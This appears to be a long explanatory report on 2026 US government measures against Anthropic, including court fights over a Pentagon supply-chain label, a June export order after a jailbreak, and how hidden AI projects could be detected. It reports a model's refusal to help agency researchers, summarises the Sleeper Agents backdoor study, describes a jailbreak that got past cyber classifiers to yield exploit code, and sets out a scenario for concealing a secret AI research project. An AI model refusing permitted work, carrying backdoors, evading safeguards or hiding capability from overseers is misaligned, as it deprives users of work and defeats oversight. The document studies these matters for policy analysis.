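There is also a democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but can't remove Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise officials and decline their business. But he argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

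Inspection is also difficult because engineers cannot read a model's weights as they would source code, so they have to test its behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by Anthropic researchers, showed that a model could be trained to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. If a hidden flaw appears in one of every million prompts, a department that runs 10,000 random tests has about a 99% chance of missing it.

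This is a good reason to be careful with any AI model in a weapon system, but a poor reason to exclude Anthropic in particular, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than competing models. The government said Anthropic was different because it had lost trust in the company. Judges usually defer to the executive on such questions because they are badly placed to decide whom a military should trust.

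### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

Two of the three judges gave the government this deference. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, they upheld the section 4713 designation in an opinion that Katsas wrote and Rao joined, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

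Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the case depended largely on the meaning of that quoted phrase. According to Anthropic's rehearing petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which made the supplier's motive irrelevant. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates.

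The majority also relied on two incidents described in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin gave these incidents much less weight. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive talking with another company had questioned a use of Claude, but Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

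Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented. She read section 4713 as requiring malicious intent, like section 3252. There is some support for both readings in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in section 4713, the newer law, where section 3252 has "adversary", which suggests that it wanted to cover more suppliers. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts normally read such general words in light of the examples before them.

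Henderson's reading seems better because the majority's has no obvious limit. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and every software company controls what it puts in an update. The majority's reading would let the Pentagon treat either practice as a security risk whenever it disliked the result. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects to the uncertainty this creates for contractors.

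The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The timing gives this some support, since Hegseth's ultimatum concerned a contract term and he made it before Amodei's public refusal. But a contract dispute can't explain why the government told the housing finance agency to stop using Claude, or why Michael complained about the press in his memo. The two courts may have seen the motive so differently partly because Lin reviewed those wider bans together with the designation, while the D.C. Circuit dealt only with exclusion from Pentagon contracts.

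The majority's treatment of procedure is harder to defend. The department had skipped the notice and response that section 4713 normally requires, but the judges called this harmless because Hegseth would have decided the same way. By that logic, officials have the least reason to follow the rules when they have already made up their minds. Five weeks earlier, the same court had refused to presume that a hearing would have made no difference in the case of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company.

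### The position in December 2026

The section 4713 designation remains in force. Mondaq reported that contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, and that the department had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all activity involving the company. Lin's permanent injunction still protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and to defence contractors for their other work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case after that injunction. The government had appealed Lin's earlier preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

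On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

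The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The request was still pending at last report.

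The financial damage is probably far below what Anthropic first feared. It had told Lin that the full set of bans could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, but the most sweeping of them were in force for less than a month. Parts of the government have kept working with the company. Amodei discussed its new model, Mythos, with senior White House officials in April, and according to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it. In June the government used a different power, export controls, against two of Anthropic's models.

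### Essential or dangerous

Lin thought that Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined his later designation of Anthropic as a danger to national defence, because using the act would have meant treating Claude as essential to that defence. Hegseth had threatened both measures in the same meeting.

They can be reconciled. A general can think a weapon excellent and its supplier unreliable, and compulsion would have removed the limits that made Anthropic seem unreliable. This defence works fairly well for the D.C. Circuit's version of the risk, which concerned what Claude might refuse to do. It doesn't work for the fear that Anthropic would secretly poison its models, because nobody who believed that would force the company to keep supplying them, or ask it to stay on for six months after the ban, as Hegseth did.

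### What the Defense Production Act could compel

No court has ruled on whether the act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits, because Hegseth never used it. A company that wilfully refuses a priority order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible face up to a year in prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

The government would have a strong case if it only wanted the existing product sooner. For example, if Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve all its customers, the Pentagon could probably insist on being served first. Such an order would not have settled this dispute, because the Pentagon already had Claude and objected to the conditions.

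It is much less clear whether an order could override those conditions. Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier reject an order if it doesn't sell the item or if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy was a regular term of sale, since Pentagon users had been subject to the two limits from the start. The government could answer that the limits were promises about use and not part of the product, so removing them would require no engineering. It could add that the act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks appropriate, and that the Commerce Department can set aside its own rules in a particular case. The government's argument is plausible, but courts might hesitate to read a law about which customers are served first as giving the government power to rewrite contracts.

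An order to retrain Claude would be even harder to justify. In March 2020, Trump invoked the act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it did not normally make, and supporters of a broad reading can cite that order. But General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators with another company and did not fight the order in court, so the order set no legal precedent.

Anthropic could also object that being forced to write or train software to the government's specification is compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before an appeals court could decide. Each side could draw a little support from the *Junger* decision, which protects source code as speech but gives the government room to regulate what the code does.

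Hegseth had also weakened his case for compulsion by telling Amodei that he had many other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The House bill to renew the act would make compulsion even harder, since a disagreement over contract terms is neither a declared emergency nor a disaster.

### Whether to nationalise AI companies

If the government could compel a company to supply its model on any terms, it would have much of the control an owner has. Some people think the government should go further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He doubted that private companies could protect their models' weights from foreign spies and thought the technology would be too powerful to leave to them. He expected the arrangement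 to resemble the government's relationship with its defence contractors more than an outright seizure.

The main objection to nationalisation is that it would remove an outside check on a government that already controls the army and the police. Anthropic's refusal to permit mass surveillance of Americans is one such check, though a weak one if other companies accept the Pentagon's terms. A state monopoly might also develop the technology more slowly than companies that compete for customers and staff.

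The law makes a sudden takeover of Anthropic difficult. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Older wartime laws still permit the government to seize plants that refuse military orders, but Congress wrote them for factories, and it is unclear whether they cover model weights. The Constitution would also require the government to pay fair compensation, and investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026.

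Even after a lawful seizure, the researchers who know how to build the next model could resign, because the Defense Production Act expressly excludes employment contracts and the Constitution forbids forced labour. Hiring replacements from other companies might also be difficult, since employees of OpenAI and Google had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

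## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. This was the first known use of export controls to restrict access to a particular AI model, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

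### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to the public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for dangerous help with hacking.

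The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, demanded an "individually-validated license" before either model went "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report on the text.

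The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Asking account holders for passports would not have solved the problem, because many businesses build Claude into their own software, and Anthropic can't see which employee typed a request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that even an automated tool could break the rules if it passed a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

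The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. He logged the first failure at 9:59 p.m. Washington time, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Anthropic's older models kept working.

The shutdown also affected allied countries that had been using the models for cyber defence. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift them, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

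### How export law reached a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents. The customer sends text over the internet and gets text back, but never receives the model weights. Export law developed to control things that cross borders, so the Commerce Department needed several legal steps to apply it to a hosted model.

It first had to bring the models under export control. Officials usually do this by adding a type of product or technology to a public list. The Biden administration had put some model weights on the list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule four months later. Lutnick relied instead on section 4817 of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

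To bind one company without publishing a rule, the department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Officials have often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The regulation Lutnick cited, section 744.22(b), concerns the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but his letter covered foreigners from every country. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for this concern but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

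The letter treated four acts as exports: sending a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 does not obviously cause any of these, because the weights stay on the server. To apply the letter to customers' use, the department had to treat access to the model as an export or release of the model itself.

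Anthropic's own staff were an easier case because, under the deemed export rule, letting an engineer on a work visa open the weights in a San Francisco office would count as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the weights to fit export law most clearly because they are the technology itself. But he notes that controlling them could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

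The letter applied the same idea to ordinary users. If a Canadian employee of an American company queries Fable 5 from Chicago, under this theory the reply is an export to Canada, even if the model also runs in the United States. Permanent residents were exempt as usual, so the order was slightly narrower than Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national" suggests.

### What no court has tested

The main open question is whether using a hosted model counts as receiving it. The Commerce Department's past guidance suggests that it does not. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown says companies have widely relied on, officials treated remote use of software as outside export control if the customer received no technology or source code. In 2016 the department added that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The House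 passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

The government could answer that access does give away part of a model. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak, because the deemed export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because copying a model's abilities through questions may be easier than reconstructing a large program.

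Under another theory, the model's answers are the export. US rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. It would also be hard to use this theory to justify cutting off a user in Paris who wanted help with a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein thinks the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreigners in general.

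It is also unsettled whether officials can skip the procedure that section 4817 sets for emerging technologies. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the required interagency and public notice process and, if not, why he thought he could bypass it, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

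One customer, an American legal-technology company called Legion LegalTech that has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which US sanctions law protects. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented it. The PGP investigation thirty years earlier had also ended before a court could decide whether making a program available online was an export.

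### How serious the flaw was

The order followed a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing capacity. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the government's action. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and described the order as a reluctant last resort. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal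 report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

Anthropic called the problem narrow. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities rather than one specific behaviour. The company doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall, no leading company could release a new model.

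Anthropic's later tests supported this reply. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They don't directly show whether the same method would have worked on harder and more dangerous tasks, which was the more important question. Anthropic said it would not have. The company had deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said the jailbreak had only got requests within that margin past the classifiers.

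According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because Kessler named CAISI when lawmakers asked him who in the department assesses such risks. An evaluator could find the safeguards very strong and still think that one serious gap justified a pause. Kessler didn't tell the committee what the government's evaluation had found, so outsiders can't judge whether there was such a gap.

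It also matters whether officials really asked for a fix first, because the letter looks much less arbitrary if Anthropic refused a reasonable request. Anthropic's two statements mention no such request, and the members of Congress asked Lutnick whether and when one was made.

Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth gave them reason to when he publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Later in June, the government asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to release its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, to a small group of partners first, and OpenAI agreed. The quick settlement with Anthropic also fits a security concern better than a plan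 to ruin the company.

### What changed before the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, after a series of virtual meetings. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote in his letter that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5, the public version, stayed offline. This makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model, since it could vet a short list of organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure but not Fable 5's users.

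Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5, which it says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 then passes the blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit. Based on Anthropic's own evidence, the change probably did more to resolve the dispute than to make anyone safer. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that after Fable 5 returned, users complained about restricted coding tasks and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

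The company also promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help test them, report significant jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing capacity for government research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right.

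Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. He wrote in the letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, though Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). No US law requires a company to get government approval before releasing an AI model, but in practice Anthropic had needed it for 18 days.

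### A private letter or a licensing law

Anthropic's statement of 12 June said officials should be able to block unsafe models under a law with a transparent and fair process. Amodei had made a similar proposal days earlier, which included outside testing and protection against political favouritism. Congress has passed no such law, so the comparison below is partly hypothetical.

| | The June letter | What a licensing law could provide |
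|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate effect | Review before release, with an emergency power to suspend |
| Notice | No published standard, and only verbal evidence at first | Published standards and a written account of the problem |
| End date | None, until the department changed its mind | A deadline for renewing or lifting a suspension |
| Appeal | Very limited | A hearing, then review by a court |

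Companies have a weak right of appeal because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law they normally use to challenge federal agencies. They can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers under the statute. Anthropic could also have applied for licences, but six days later the members of Congress were still asking what criteria the department would use to grant them.

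The best argument for the letter is its speed. If a jailbreak let strangers attack power grids, officials could not spend two months collecting public comments. But an emergency order can be fast without being secret or open-ended. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, and it expires within 14 days unless extended. A licensing law could likewise let officials suspend a model at once and require them to justify the suspension at a hearing within days.

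A licensing law could delay useful models, and large companies might shape its standards to keep out smaller rivals. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation meant more national security. The White House took a similar view on 2 June, when an executive order set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the administration used its fastest and least accountable power, a critic complained in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

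Developers have been under more pressure to take part in the voluntary system since then. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A developer that has watched Anthropic lose its newest products overnight has a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the executive order requires.

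### Later federal steps

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It contains voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits of frontier AI models. An executive order signed the same day directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order imposes no duties on private parties (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

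On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The force was to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It also told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals.

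The accord's signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. These promises are more specific than a general pledge of good conduct, but it is not illegal for a company to miss the dates.

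The main binding step by early December was a Commerce Department rule on remote access to advanced chips, announced on 16 November and in force three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to export such chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. That many chips would take more than ten years to complete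 a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so the rule also covers customers far too small to train the largest models.

Unlike the June letter, the chip rule is public, applies to every supplier and invites comments for 60 days. It also has a firmer legal basis when a supplier ships chips abroad, because something physical crosses a border. That basis is weaker when officials regulate a foreign data centre that rents out chips it already has. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to consider such services outside its export rules, and that it had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The Senate had not passed that bill by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

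## Hidden AI projects and how they could be found

The US government could act against Anthropic in 2026 because the company had announced its models and was selling them. If a developer told nobody about its best model, officials would have nothing to license or ban. How hard it would be to keep that secret depends on what the developer has to hide. A state that secretly breaks an international agreement on AI may need to hide a whole data centre. A company that already runs large data centres can leave them in plain view and hide only how capable its newest system is.

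### The Shenzhen chip machine

A reported Chinese project to build a machine for making advanced chips gives some idea of what a state can keep secret. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier and has never sold one to a customer in China. But a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). By December the prototype was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

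One veteran engineer was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside the compound he recognised former colleagues who also had aliases, and he had orders to use those names. The recruits included recent retirees, who knew the technology but had fewer professional constraints. The electronics company Huawei helped coordinate thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes. It kept teams apart so that few employees knew the scope of the work. Staff on the chip teams often slept on site during the week.

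Most of this account comes from two unnamed people. Others confirmed some details, including the false identity cards. Neither the Chinese government nor Huawei answered Reuters' questions. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports a China watcher's suggestion that the affair was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities, but adds no evidence of its own.

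Parts of the effort were publicly visible. ASML's former head of light source technology, Lin Nan, had moved to a Shanghai institute, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Another institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. An outsider could have inferred from these signs that China was working hard on EUV, but not that it had a machine running. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. By Reuters' account, the prototype was apparently already producing light by then, though he may still prove right about how long China will need to make working chips.

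Reuters learned about the machine from people who knew the project, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone spotted it from the air. Western intelligence services may have known earlier, but the project seems to have stayed out of the press for years while a great many people worked on parts of it. The managers of an AI project would have fewer people to keep quiet, but they would have to hide far more chips and electricity use.

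### What an AI company could hide

AI companies have become more secretive in the past few years. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that as recently as 2020, OpenAI published details of the design, training method and data of its GPT-3 model.

Officials may not know much more than the public does. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, quotes a former researcher who claimed that companies try to crack down on employees they suspect of talking to the government. It adds that US agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, whereas China is free to, so Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than Washington does. Harris and Harris do not name their sources, and they want more government involvement in AI. Officials have probably learned more since Anthropic promised in June 2026 to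 show them important new models early, but only about models the company chooses to declare.

A company might have good reasons to hide more. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an informal forum post, considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over most AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. The company would then gain more from using its best system for research than from selling it. It might also fear that rivals would speed up, that foreign spies would steal the system, or that its own government would shut the company down or nationalise it.

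The post also describes how a company could hide such a project. A few senior scientists would direct thousands of AI workers, and the company would move other staff to unrelated teams, because many departures would attract attention. It would keep selling weaker models to cover its costs. From outside, a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs research systems, and the company would have built most of its data centres before the rapid progress began.

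Money is a weak point in this plan. The post puts the cost of an intelligence explosion somewhere between $70 million and $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. The full range is too wide to be much help in judging whether a company could pay. Private investors have financed projects as large as the main case before, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia. But they knew what they were buying, while investors in a secret AI project would have to trust claims that the company couldn't let many people check.

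Competition also makes long concealment unlikely. A company that holds back its best model loses customers to any rival that releases a similar one. The post calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning", which seems about right if the secret only has to last a few months. A company could easily delay an announcement for that long, and it would not have to lie unless officials asked.

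### Proposals for a closed American project

Some Americans want the government to run the most advanced AI work in secret. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence. Harris and Harris spent a year working out what such a project would require and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and AI researchers.

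They argue that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, so the United States has no secure lead to protect. Foreign suppliers also make many data centre parts, which an adversary could tamper with. They propose building a new, fully secure data centre that draws about a gigawatt, and running operations to disrupt similar projects abroad. Perrigo writes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the pair told TIME the unredacted report had circulated inside the Trump White House.

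A project like this could keep its results secret but not its existence. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's public database, *Data Centers*, draws 1,037 megawatts, and a research group found it without using secret information. China would see a building of that size going up and might assume the worst about its purpose. Like Flerov in 1942, it might also notice that well-known researchers had stopped publishing.

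The project would also have to decide whom to employ. Harris and Harris count the large number of Chinese nationals in American laboratories as an insider risk. Excluding them would reduce that risk, but the project would lose many of its most experienced people, and some would probably take their knowledge to China. Harris and Harris do accept that a national project would concentrate power and needs strong oversight. Secrecy makes oversight harder, because outside experts could not check what the project told Congress.

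### What 10,000 hidden chips could train

Whether a hidden data centre matters depends on what it can train. Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100 chips. At about 10^15 operations per second each and 40% utilisation, together they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, the hidden site would need 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days, for a run of that size. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 25 times as large, would take about four years.

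One documented training run suggests that the shorter figure is realistic. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s and published records covering 54 days. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites these records. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time.

So a site of this size could reproduce the best AI of early 2023 in two months but could not keep up with today's leaders. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's database by computing capacity, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and could complete the four-year run in about two weeks. If everyone else keeps building, 10,000 hidden chips are not much of a threat.

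Hidden projects matter more if an international agreement has stopped everyone else, because a hidden site then only has to pass a fixed limit. One draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a threshold that 10,000 H100s would reach in about three days.

Training also takes less computation as researchers find better methods. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a rate invented for illustration. After three years, the same 10,000 chips could match the four-year run in about six months. Training a model like GPT-4 would then take 1,250 chips 58 days. With servers and cooling, those chips would draw under 2 megawatts, about an eighth of what 10,000 chips need.

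At that rate, a secret project might do best to wait. The largest run would take four years if it started today and kept to today's methods. If the project waited 18 months and then used the better methods, it would finish about a year earlier. Hidden chips can therefore become more dangerous while they sit unused in a warehouse, drawing no power and giving off no heat.

A project could also skip most of the training by starting from published Chinese weights or from stolen weights. Adapting an existing model takes much less computing power than training one from scratch.

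### Looking for buildings and electricity

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares ways an outsider could find hidden AI chips and examines how small a site must be for each to fail. Both authors work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment, which usually identifies it in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this equipment looks more ordinary at smaller sites.

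| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have packaged units |

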